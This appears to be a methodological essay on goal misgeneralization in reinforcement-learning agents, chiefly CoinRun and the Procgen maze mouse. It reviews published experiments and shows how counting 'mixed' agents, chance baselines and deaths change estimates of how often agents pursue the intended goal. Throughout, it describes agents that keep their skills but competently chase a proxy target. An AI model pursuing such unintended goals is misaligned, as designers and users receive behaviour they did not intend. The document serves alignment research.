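# Classifying AI agents that pursue the intended goal in some situations and a proxy in others

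## The question and the two agents that raise it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers wanted. The best-known demonstrations come from simple video games, where a researcher can move one object and watch where the agent goes. Each has an intended target, which the designers rewarded and wanted the agent to pursue, and a proxy, which accompanied the target in training but can be separated from it later. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a level in training, the coin is the intended target and the right-hand end is a proxy.

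A mixed agent is a single trained agent that pursues the intended target in some situations and a proxy in others. Anyone sorting trained agents into those that learned the intended target and those that learned a proxy has to decide where to put the mixed agents, and that decision can greatly change the result.

### How reward trains an agent

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, a program called the agent receives an observation, such as the current image on a game screen, and picks an action, such as moving left. The designers supply a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what just happened. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent's way of choosing actions is called its policy, and in the cases below the policy is a neural network.

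Training increases the average, over many plays of the game, of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained both of the agents discussed here in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They set γ to 0.999, and in the coin game they gave a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. A coin reached after 100 steps therefore adds about 9.0 to the sum, and one reached after 500 steps adds about 6.1, regardless of why the agent went there.

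In a game where the coin always sits against the right-hand wall, a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads for the wall make the same moves and earn the same reward on every training level. Therefore, no amount of further training on such levels gives the coin policy an advantage over the wall policy.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues state this formally. They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended target. Such a level never provides a training signal against pursuing the proxy. That signal has to come from diverging situations, where the target and the proxy require different actions.

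A few diverging situations in training may not be enough to prevent an agent from pursuing the proxy. Suppose that the total reward on a level runs from 0 to 1, that a share α of the training levels are diverging, and that training stops at a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each diverging level, so its average loss is at most α. With one diverging level in a hundred, that is a loss of at most 0.01, which imperfect training might never remove. How often this happens depends on factors the proof leaves out.

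Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two versions of the same network can both do well in training but behave differently in testing. Which version training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of pattern it picks up most readily) and on chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

In at least one case, chance strongly affects which goal an agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse usually went for the gem, so it followed colour rather than shape. The designers' reward had left open which of the two it should follow. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* followed this up with more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze, and found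 that retraining by the same procedure with only a different random seed could change the preference.

### What counts as misgeneralizing a goal

Many trained systems fail in new situations without misgeneralizing a goal. Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent that moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. In training, a scripted bot always visits the spheres in that order, and the agent does well by following it.

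The researchers then tried two changes. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the partner with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot competently around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward. It still had its skills, but it used them to pursue the proxy "follow the partner" instead of the intended goal "visit the spheres in the right order".

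The reward function was correct throughout, but the agent scored badly on it. This separates goal misgeneralization from the more familiar problem of a badly written reward, where the agent scores highly but doesn't do what the designers wanted.

Shah and colleagues call an agent's behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can describe the behaviour as doing that task well. They explicitly require no "desire" and no inner representation of a goal, so using words like "goal" and "pursue" for a small game-playing network does not credit it with wishes. Whether anything inside the network corresponds to the observer's description is a separate question.

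### CoinRun and the maze

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not met before. The character starts at the far left of the level, and the coin is at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character takes the coin, dies or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. Software generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a revised CoinRun in the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 games with software-generated levels, and lists CoinRun's hazards as stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms.

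The standard game already puts the coin at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues kept that arrangement for training, but in their test the coin can be anywhere the character can reach. The intended target is the coin, and the proxy is the right-hand end of the level, although they note that other descriptions, such as "go to the tall wall that faces left", would also fit the training levels.

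The maze game comes from the same benchmark. A mouse has to find the only piece of cheese in a maze of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 squares. The standard version places the cheese at random, so this time Langosco and colleagues had to change the training mazes, where they always put the cheese in the top-right corner. They then tested the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The cheese is the intended target and the corner is the proxy.

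They also trained mice with looser versions of this rule. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later studied the internals of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, which describes 15 of them. Network n was trained with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right n by n block of the maze. Each network trained on 100,000 mazes over 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. Its only input is a small colour image of the maze. The paper concentrates on network 5.

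The size of the block affects what training can teach. With a block of one square, a mouse that runs to the corner always gets the cheese and never needs to respond to it. With a block of 5 by 5 squares, a mouse that runs straight to the corner square will sometimes miss the cheese, so training rewards some response to the cheese itself, but only when the cheese is near the corner. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, so the agent is under even less pressure to respond to it.

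Moving the object does not always create a diverging situation. If the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, a mouse heading for the corner gets it anyway. A character running to the end of a CoinRun level may bump into the coin. Such episodes are no evidence about which target the agent was pursuing, and a record that includes them needs some correction before it is very informative.

### Why people count cases

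A single demonstration proves that goal misgeneralization can happen, but people who worry about future AI systems want to know more, and documented cases are one of the few kinds of evidence available. Hadshar (2023) compiled a database for this purpose, *Collected empirical evidence for misalignment and power-seeking behavior in AI*. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) draws on that database, the literature, and interviews with researchers, and finds the examples of goal misgeneralization "sparse, open to interpretation, and not in themselves harmful".

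The base rate is the share of agents in a collection that the person counting has coded as pursuing the intended target. It gives a starting estimate for a system that nobody has tested yet. If seven out of ten past agents pursued the intended target when it and the proxy required different behavior, then 70% is a reasonable first guess at the chance that the eleventh will do the same, which can then be adjusted for whatever else is known about it.

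A fairly serious objection to this, even before any question of coding, is that people publish surprising failures. An agent that always went to the cheese would be less interesting to publish, and a database of evidence for misalignment has no particular reason to include it. A share calculated from such a collection applies only to that collection, and extending it to trained agents in general needs a separate argument.

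But suppose the collection is perfectly representative. In this invented example, it holds ten agents, and researchers have watched each of them in many situations where the proxy and the intended target diverge. Three agents always pursue the proxy, three always pursue the intended target, and the other four pursue the proxy in some situations and the intended target in others. Everyone agrees on these observations.

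The share of the ten agents that pursue the intended target depends on how the four mixed agents are counted. Counting them as proxy cases, because each sometimes pursued the wrong target, gives three out of ten, or 30%. Counting them as intended cases, because each clearly can pursue the right target and often does, gives seven out of ten, or 70%. A reader who sees only the 30% figure will conclude that training usually fails to produce the goal that designers want, while one who sees only the 70% figure will conclude that it usually succeeds.

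The gap of 40 percentage points is the share of mixed agents in the collection, so gathering more cases does not close it. A thousand agents in the same proportions would give a count of 300 or 700, depending on how the mixed agents are classified. That is still 30% or 70%, even though the statistical uncertainty would be small.

### Three questions that run together

Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "it learned the proxy", which people use to answer three different questions.

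We can describe what the agent did by recording which situations it faced, where it went in each, and how often it would have reached the coin or the cheese by accident. More test episodes make this description more precise.

Observing more episodes helps less in determining what produces the behaviour, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Mini and colleagues found that one network goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, and they describe it as having several goals that depend on context. Someone else might say it has a single peculiar goal, or a set of habits that shouldn't be called a goal. Choosing between these descriptions requires at least examining how the network's choice varies from maze to maze, and preferably experimenting on its internals.

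The agent's label depends on the definition used, and the published definitions leave room for choice. Langosco and colleagues, for instance, require that the agent earn low reward in the new situations, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low".

Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese in 60 out of 100 diverging mazes. That count describes the mouse's behavior, and it would be the same whether the network contains two competing goals or one strange one. Studying the network can't determine whether 60 out of 100 is enough to call the mouse a success, because that depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose.

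## Separating pursuit from accident in CoinRun

Applying such a threshold requires counting how often the agent pursues the target. In CoinRun, the share of levels on which the character takes the coin is a misleading measure, because the character starts at the left and runs right, so it meets many coins on the way whether or not it is pursuing them.

When the coin lies on the way to the wall, the level ends as soon as the character touches it, so nobody can check whether the character would have carried on. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early write-up of the experiment, reports that the agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident but often missed it and went on to the end of the level.

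Taking one coin can be weak evidence that an agent seeks coins. To use invented numbers, suppose a coin-seeking agent takes the coin on 90% of levels, and an agent that ignores coins but runs right takes it on 55%. Taking one coin then multiplies the odds that the agent is a coin-seeker by 90/55, or about 1.6. If the coin lies well away from the runner's route, so that the coin-seeker takes it on 85% of levels and the runner on 5%, taking it multiplies the odds by 17.

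This is why only diverging situations count. In CoinRun, whether a level is one of them depends on both the coin's position and the route a wall-seeking character would take. For example, the character would run into a coin on the ground if it walked, but would pass over the coin if it happened to jump at that point. Other cases are easy to judge. A character that jumps on the spot at the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it, has pursued the proxy.

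### Dying and getting stuck

Many levels end before the character reaches either the coin or the wall. It may touch a saw at step 20, or stop in front of an obstacle until the 1,000-step time limit set by Cobbe and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability. In their conference slides, they illustrate it by changing the contrast of the input image, which distorts what the agent sees without moving the coin.

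The reward does not distinguish this outcome from misgeneralization, because a character that dies gets zero and so does one that runs skilfully to the end and leaves the coin behind. Whether the episode timed out does not distinguish them either. On *CoinRun videos*, a web page that accompanies the work of Shah and colleagues, the agent dodges monsters and obstacles on its way to the end of the level, and the episode eventually times out with zero reward. Coding every timeout as "stuck" would therefore misclassify the clearest cases of goal misgeneralization as lack of skill. The researcher needs to know the character's position as well as its reward.

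The rate at which an agent takes the coin depends on whether we count levels where it dies or gets stuck. In an invented example, an agent plays 100 levels with randomly placed coins. It takes the coin on 50, reaches the end without it on 30, and dies or gets stuck on 20. Counting every level, it took the coin 50% of the time. Leaving out the 20 failures raises the rate to 62.5% (50 out of 80), which makes the agent look much more interested in coins even though its behavior is the same.

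Leaving out all the failures biases the result. Taking the coin ends the level, so a character that takes it faces no further hazards. A character that passes the coin has to survive the rest of the level to be recorded as reaching the end, so some of the characters that died had already passed the coin. Suppose that 12 of the 20 failures happened after the character passed the coin and 8 before it got there. Only the 8 are uninformative, so the agent took the coin on 50 of 92 informative levels, about 54%.

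An agent's failures can also depend on its goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show a *CoinRun* level where the coin lies just in front of some monsters. Their ordinary agent stays at the left and never approaches. An agent they trained to seek coins jumps straight to the coin, which ends the level before it has to get past the monsters. The ordinary agent fails partly because the place it is heading for is beyond the monsters, though its failure looks like a lack of skill.

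### The invisible-coin baseline

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, starting from zero. They plotted two outcomes for each agent. One is capability failure, in which the character dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which the character misses the coin but reaches the end.

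They measured capability failure on the kind of level the agent had trained on, but misgeneralization on levels where the coin was always in a random place. This matters for anyone who wants to reuse the plot. The two rates come from different levels, so subtracting both from 100% does not give the share of coins taken, and the rate of deaths on random-coin levels is missing. (The 2021 write-up reads as though both rates came from random-coin levels.)

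The same plot includes a baseline for coins touched by accident. The researchers measured how often the character would touch an invisible "coin" and used this to derive the misgeneralization rate of a "fully misgeneralizing" policy, one that behaves as if no coin were there. The agent whose coin never moved during training misgeneralized less often than this baseline. On its face, this suggests even this agent sometimes went to the coin on purpose.

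But there is another possible explanation, and the paper's description of the baseline, one sentence in the text and one in a caption, is too short to rule it out. On 100 levels, a hypothetical agent that is indifferent to coins might touch the invisible coin on 40, reach the end without touching it on 50, and die or get stuck without touching it on 10. If the baseline is the share of levels on which the character did not touch the coin, it is 60%. The agent's misgeneralization rate is 50%, because it counts only the levels where the agent reached the end without the coin. The agent is 10 points below the baseline because it died or got stuck on 10 levels, even though it never pursued a coin.

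If the baseline instead counts only characters that reached the end, ordinary deaths affect both sides equally. Deaths could then explain the gap only if the agent died more often when it could see the coin. This is possible because the network never saw a coin in the middle of a level during training, and the unfamiliar image might disrupt its timing. The baseline would also need to come from a character as skilled as the agent, and it is unclear from the description which policy produced it. The gap may therefore reflect a little coin-seeking, but it is poor evidence of that without the death rates on the random-coin levels.

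Changing the training levels has a much larger effect. When 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, misgeneralization fell sharply, and more randomization reduced it further. A reader of the 2021 write-up, adamShimi, estimated from its version of the plot that 2% randomization cut the frequency to about a third. He also noticed that capability failures became more common as randomization increased, and asked why.

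More deaths could explain part of such a drop, since a character that dies never reaches the end. To explain all of it, two of every three characters that used to run to the end would have to die or get stuck instead. The agents more likely learned to go to the coin, as Langosco and colleagues conclude.

The result is surprising because an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 2% of the available reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can stop at a proxy-pursuing policy when levels where the goal and the proxy diverge are this rare, but in CoinRun it mostly continued past such a policy.

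### A replication at DeepMind

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has some memory of earlier frames, which the original agent lacked. They averaged over 10 training runs with different random seeds and tested on 1,000 episodes. They confirmed the main finding that an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level runs to the end and typically ignores a coin in the middle.

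This agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was made invisible. If it had regularly steered towards coins, hiding them should have lowered its reward. This comparison is more convincing than the baseline in the original paper because the same agent plays in both conditions, so its skill at avoiding monsters and its tendency to get stuck affect both results about equally.

Averages can still hide opposing effects. An agent that went out of its way for some coins and happened to swerve around others would earn the same reward with the coin visible or invisible. Across the 10 training runs, one coin-seeking agent could also offset one that avoids coins. And "nearly" leaves room for a small effect. But a strong attraction to the coin would be hard to reconcile with this result, so it is more likely that deaths, or at most a slight attraction, explain the gap in the original experiment.

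The chance rate, meaning how often an agent that ignores the coin would take it by accident, also depends on how researchers place the coin. Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid, while Langosco and colleagues used any location the character could reach. Coins that always rest on a surface may lie in the agent's path more or less often than coins placed another way, so a chance rate measured on one set of levels does not carry over to another.

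The replication also varied the training levels. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, even though it had never trained with one in the left or middle part. Shah and colleagues measured average reward, which deaths can only lower, so more deaths cannot explain this improvement. The result therefore supports the reading that modest variety in coin placement during training changes what the agent pursues.

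### Fifty thousand levels

Armstrong and colleagues report the most precise coin-taking rates. They followed the original training procedure, training an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place. The agent took the coin on 59.13% of the new levels. Without a baseline for how often an agent would reach the coin by accident, this rate doesn't show that the agent pursued the coin on most levels.

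Their baseline is a simple program that moves right while jumping or pressing down at random. It took the coin on 55.50% of levels. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than this program, which cannot see the coin. With 50,000 levels, the sampling error on that difference is about 0.3 points. The difference is therefore not explained by luck in the choice of levels, but it might be explained by luck in training, since these figures describe one trained agent. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's advantage comes from avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. They examined its play and found it running past coins and then jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall.

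They compared it with agents trained by ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). ACE starts with an agent trained on the usual levels and lets it explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward information. The algorithm compares the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produces two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for taking the coin. A person looks at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the intended one. The agent then trains on the chosen candidate for another 100,000 steps, still without any real reward.

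This ACE agent took the coin on 71.70% of the test levels. Where the two goals diverged, it turned back from the right-hand wall to fetch a coin it had passed. Fortune (2023) reported that Stuart Armstrong, co-founder and chief technology officer of ACE's developer, Aligned AI, had seen good progress even with half of the 50 example levels.

ACE is proprietary. The paper describes the algorithm's inputs and outputs, but not how it turns one into the other, so outside researchers cannot readily reproduce the result. The rates also cannot be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score looks quite different from the earlier plot, and say a coauthor of the earlier paper confirmed that the two teams used different baselines.

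The "prudent" ACE agent maximizes the average of the two candidate rewards, without a human choosing between them. This average gives half a point for the coin and half a point for reaching the right-hand end, so the agent is a mixed agent by construction. It took the coin on 65.42% of levels.

The agent's best plan on a given level depends on the rules. If taking the coin ends the level, as in the standard game, an agent that takes the coin first loses the half point for reaching the end. It should run to the end and then come back for the coin, provided the way back is passable and safe. Where it isn't, the agent can get only one of the two rewards. A single fixed reward function can therefore lead the agent to go first to the proxy, the end of the level, on some levels and only to the coin on others.

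### Correcting for chance

A rate of 59.13% means little until it is placed between what an indifferent agent would score and what a competent coin-seeker would score. Let p be the observed rate, b the chance rate and c the rate of a competent coin-seeker. Suppose the agent pursues the coin on a share s of levels, where it succeeds at rate c, and ignores it on the others, where it takes the coin by accident at rate b. Then

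p = sc + (1 − s)b, which gives s = (p − b)/(c − b).

Shah and colleagues use a formula of the same form for another game, in which an agent chops trees. They score the agent's "affinity" for trees on a scale where acting at random scores 0 and chopping as greedily as possible scores 1.

Armstrong and colleagues do not make this calculation for CoinRun, but it can be done with their figures. With the rightward program as b and the ACE agent as c, the ordinary agent scores 3.63/16.20, or about 22%. The last column below is calculated the same way from the published rates.

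| Agent | Levels with coin taken | Points above baseline | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rightward program | 55.50% | 0 | 0% (by definition) |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 22% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 | 61% |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 16.20 | 100% (by definition) |

Although the agent collected a majority of the coins, its corrected share of pursuit is fairly small, and even 22% is probably too high. The chance rate should come from an agent that ignores coins but is otherwise as skilled as the one under test. The rightward program jumps regardless of what is ahead, so it runs into monsters and lava, and when it dies early it misses coins it would have bumped into later. A more skilled agent that ignored coins would survive longer and probably collect more of them by accident. If it collected 57.5%, the corrected share would fall to 1.63/14.20,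 or about 11%, and if it collected 59.13%, the share would be zero.

The invisible-coin result at DeepMind, where a skilled agent earned about the same whether or not it could see the coin, suggests that most or all of the 3.63 points come from skill. The error could conceivably run the other way, because a skilled agent might jump over a coin that a clumsier one would hit by accident.

The upper end of the scale is doubtful too. The ACE agent trained only briefly on its estimated reward, after 200 million steps of ordinary training, and there is no reason to think that 71.70% is the most a coin-seeker can achieve. *PPO Agent playing procgen-coinrun-easy* describes an agent that averaged about 9.06 out of 10 over 64 episodes of ordinary CoinRun. This weakly suggests that a higher score is possible, but the agent played on the easy setting, so its score is not a ceiling for random-coin levels.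 If a competent coin-seeker could reach 90% on those levels, the ordinary agent's corrected share would be 3.63/34.50, about 11%, even with the low chance rate, and 5% with a chance rate of 57.5%.

The formula also assumes that the agent switches cleanly between pursuing the coin and ignoring it. The prudent ACE agent breaks that assumption because its reward depends on both the coin and the end on every level. Its 61% is a reasonable measure of how far its coin-taking lies between the two reference points, but not of the share of levels on which it pursued the coin.

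### Matched levels

A better test would compare the character's paths through copies of a level that differ only in the coin, with no need for a separate program to estimate the chance rate. According to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the games in the Procgen Benchmark are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A researcher can therefore attribute any change in the path either to the coin or to randomness in the agent's choice of actions.

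The researcher would first run the agent with the coin present but invisible, recording the character's route and whether it touched the coin's position. This gives the rate at which this agent, given its skills and death rate, reaches the coin by chance. The second run would use the same level with the coin visible in the same place. For the third run, the researcher would move the visible coin to a reachable spot off the recorded route. The agent should rarely take the coin there by accident, so each coin taken is much stronger evidence of pursuit.

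Comparing results level by level also shows differences that are lost in the averages. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 levels, the agent takes the coin on 540 levels whether or not it is visible, on 60 only when it is visible, on 20 only when it is invisible, and on 380 in neither case. The overall rates look nearly identical, at 60% with the coin visible and 56% with it invisible. But on the 440 levels where the agent missed the invisible coin, it took the visible coin 60 times, or about 14%.

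Some of those 60 will be noise. Many agents pick their actions partly at random, so two runs of the same level can differ even when the coin is unchanged. If noise produced the 20 reversed cases, it probably also produced about 20 of the 60, which leaves roughly 40 out of 440, or about 9%. Repeating the invisible-coin run would measure the noise directly.

The researcher should also record every time the character dies or stops completely, and whether this happens before or after it passes the coin. An agent trained with coins all over the level could play the same levels to set the upper end of the scale. Replacing the coin with a harmless object would show whether the agent responds to coins in particular or to anything unfamiliar in its path.

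Much of this is simpler in a maze, because the map shows the decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner.

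## How the maze agent's choice depends on where the cheese lies

The mazes in the standard game have no loops or sealed-off areas, so exactly one route connects any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. Its routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner therefore begin together and split at a single decision square, unless one target lies on the way to the other. Every maze with a decision square is a diverging situation, and a program can find that square from the map alone.

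Whether a maze has a single decision square, where the mouse has to commit itself, depends on the software that builds the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote their own version of the game, with mazes of a fixed size and walls made of randomly placed blocks. These mazes can have several equally short routes to the cheese, so they may have no such square. Counts of what a mouse does at decision squares apply to the original kind of maze.

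### The 5,239 mazes

Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 maze numbers at random from a range of a million and had network 5 (trained with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 block) play each maze once. They threw out the mazes without a decision square, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

It is unclear exactly which mazes make up the 5,239. According to the paper, the researchers also discarded every maze with the cheese inside the 5 by 5 block, because they wanted to test the mouse outside its training conditions and because such cheese is probably only a few steps from the decision square. Two members of the team, Peli and Alex, published a longer account of the statistics as a forum post. They mention removing only the mazes without a decision square, yet they also end up with 5,239. Both accounts can be complete only if no maze with a decision square had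 cheese inside the block, but the paper's second reason for discarding those mazes implies that some did.

This matters because the mouse reaches cheese inside the block nearly every time, as it was trained to. If those mazes stayed in the sample, the rate for unfamiliar cheese positions is lower than 71.4%. If they made up 10% of the sample and the mouse succeeded in all of them, its rate in the rest would be (71.4 − 10)/90, or about 68%. If they made up 20%, it would be about 64%. The rate in the rest would fall below half only if they made up more than 43% of the sample, so the mouse probably reached the cheese in most of the unfamiliar mazes too.

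In their first write-up of the project, Mini and colleagues give a slightly lower figure of 69.1%, from a separate analysis that fitted a prediction on 8,000 mazes and checked it on 2,000 more. The 2.3-point gap is a little larger than random sampling of mazes would usually produce, so the mazes may also have been screened differently.

The other 28.6% of runs include some in which the mouse goes neither to the cheese nor to the corner, and others in which it heads for the corner but stops short. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later project on the same network, describes getting stuck in some unexpected part of the maze as very rare but gives no rate, and the 71.4% figure comes with no breakdown of the failures. Reporting the whole remainder as "pursued the proxy" therefore overstates how often the agent did so by an unknown, probably small, amount.

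### One network among fifteen

The 71.4% rate is compatible with Langosco and colleagues' finding that the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, because their mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner itself. Mini and colleagues report something similar about the most narrowly trained mice. Networks 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the 5 by 5 block, so the researchers left both out of their comparison between networks.

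Networks 1 and 2 also give a rough idea of how often a mouse heading for the corner reaches cheese by chance. If this happened often on side branches, these networks should have collected a good deal of cheese there. Mini and colleagues don't report how much the networks collected, so this is weaker evidence than a proper baseline, but it suggests that accidents explain little of the 71.4%.

Langosco and colleagues also tested how the size of the training block affects success when the cheese can be anywhere. Success rises as the block grows from 1 square across to 16, but the mouse keeps using location as a guide until the block is quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, because in a large block the corner is a poor guide to the cheese's location. In the discussion under Peli and Alex's post, Alex reports that even network 15 sometimes goes to the top-right corner. No maze is larger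 than 25 by 25 squares, so a 15 by 15 block covers all of many mazes and a large part of the rest.

The networks trained until they got the cheese in nearly every training maze, so too little training does not explain this behaviour. Another member of the team retrained networks with the same architecture and saw similar behaviour, so it is not specific to one training run.

"The maze agent" is therefore too ambiguous to name an entry in a collection of cases unless it includes the network number. Network 1 is close to a pure proxy case, network 5 is mixed, and network 15 is probably close to pursuing the intended target.

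### Predicting where the mouse goes

Mini and colleagues tested whether eleven features of a maze predict whether the mouse gets the cheese. Ten are distances between pairs of landmarks (the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the 5 by 5 block), with each pair measured both in a straight line and in steps along the corridors. The eleventh is the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the game grid.

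Their method, logistic regression, estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a set of measurements. It multiplies each measurement by a coefficient, adds the products and a constant (the intercept) to get a total z, and converts z to the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A negative coefficient therefore means that a larger measurement makes the outcome less likely.

The researchers fitted the coefficients on 80% of the mazes and checked the predictions on the other 20%, repeating this with different random splits. Their fitting method penalized large coefficients, which tends to push the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero.

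Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time, because the mouse usually gets the cheese. Six of the features, each used alone, predicted the outcome more accurately than this. The best was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5 by 5 block, at 77.5%. The position of the decision square was not informative on its own, since its four distances to the top-right square or the block all did slightly worse than always guessing "cheese".

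The coefficients of three features kept the same sign when the researchers combined them with other features, and a regression on these three predicted 82.4% of outcomes correctly. All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is more likely to get cheese that is close to the corner and to the decision square. The table also gives the accuracy when the regression leaves out one of the three.

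| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

In 1,000 mazes, always guessing "cheese" would be wrong about 286 times. The regression on the three distances would be wrong about 176 times, a bit more than a third fewer.

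A reader can't use the formula with the intercept of 1.355 to calculate the probability that the mouse gets the cheese in a particular maze, because neither the paper nor the post states the units of the distances. The units can't be grid squares, because cheese 10 squares from the corner would then give z = 1.355 − 14.05, or about −12.7, even before subtracting anything for the other two distances. That is a probability of about 3 in a million, but the mouse gets the cheese in most mazes.

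Mini and colleagues probably put the distances on a common scale, for example by measuring each in standard deviations from its average, but this is a guess. Without knowing the scale, readers can tell the direction of each effect from the coefficients, but not how much one extra square matters. The researchers warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients and put more weight on the signs and their stability.

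The last column of the table is more useful for comparing the features, because accuracy does not depend on the units. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, while leaving out either of the other features lowers it by less than one.

### Overlapping distances

Those two small losses understate how much the two distances matter together. The distance from the cheese to the top-right square alone predicts 77.3% of outcomes, and adding both distances from the decision square raises this by about 5 points. Removing only one of them lowers accuracy slightly because the other provides much of the same information. Cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line (the correlation is 0.886).

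When features overlap like this, it is hard to separate their effects in a regression. The variance inflation factor, a common check, measures how much the overlap increases the uncertainty of a coefficient. Peli and Alex treat values above 4 as a warning. The factors for the two distances from the decision square are 4.64 and 4.66, which means the overlap roughly doubles the standard error of each coefficient. The factor for the distance from the cheese to the corner is 1.05, so that distance barely overlaps with the other two.

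The researchers' main safeguard was to check whether coefficients changed sign. They ran the regression on 2,000 random splits of the mazes with all six individually useful features, and only the three in the table never changed sign. They also tried 200 random subsets of the features. The paper reports that the three never changed sign here either, but according to the earlier post, the distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times.

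This is probably harmless. The set of six also includes the distance from the cheese to the 5 by 5 block, which is almost the same measurement, and both have variance inflation factors of about 108 when all six features are included. Any subset that contained both could easily give one of them the wrong sign. The two accounts also differ on the six-feature regression, where the paper gives the coefficient of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese as +0.523 and the post gives it as −0.523. Both accounts say that this feature kept its sign, so the plus is most likely a misprint.

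Peli and Alex dismiss some of the other features too quickly. Besides the three distances, they tried including the number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%, but the new coefficient was positive, which, taken literally, would mean that a longer walk between the cheese and the corner makes the mouse more likely to get the cheese. On its own, the feature has a negative coefficient. They treat the positive sign as an artefact and say that it matches no intuitive mechanism.

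There is a fairly intuitive explanation, however. In a maze without loops, the walk from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, so its length is the distance from the cheese to the decision square plus the distance from there to the corner. The regression already includes the first distance, so the added feature in effect measures the second. A mouse that weighs the walk to the cheese against the walk to the corner should choose the cheese more often when the corner is far away, which would give a positive coefficient.

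Another of their regressions fits this reading. When they also added the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 by 5 block, that distance got a large positive coefficient, and the coefficient for steps from the cheese to the corner fell from 1.099 to 0.038. This would be expected if both features were standing in for the distance the mouse still has to go to the corner. The first write-up had also found a positive coefficient of this kind, which surprised the researchers. These results don't prove that the distance to the corner influences the mouse, since coefficients that change sign are generally unreliable, but that distance is a better candidate than the post allows.

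### Does straight-line distance to the cheese matter?

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the least certain of the three features. Training discounts later rewards, so a mouse that maximized its discounted reward would consider how many steps away the cheese is. It would have no reason to consider the straight-line distance, because it cannot walk through walls. If cheese that is close on the screen attracts the mouse even when the walk is long, the mouse is responding to how the maze looks. Mini and colleagues draw this conclusion and describe the mouse's pursuit of the cheese as "perceptually activated".

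The evidence for this is weak. When Peli and Alex repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, leaving out this distance did not reduce accuracy, although their other results held up. They call this result their biggest source of doubt about the feature. Alex adds that his main change to the first write-up would be not to present the effect as a headline result. The later paper says its conclusions held on a second set of 10,000 mazes and does not mention this exception.

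The researchers also ran the same regression for networks 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for the distance from the cheese to the corner and for the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese are negative in all 13 networks. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. Some of these negative values are tiny, such as −0.040 for network 10.

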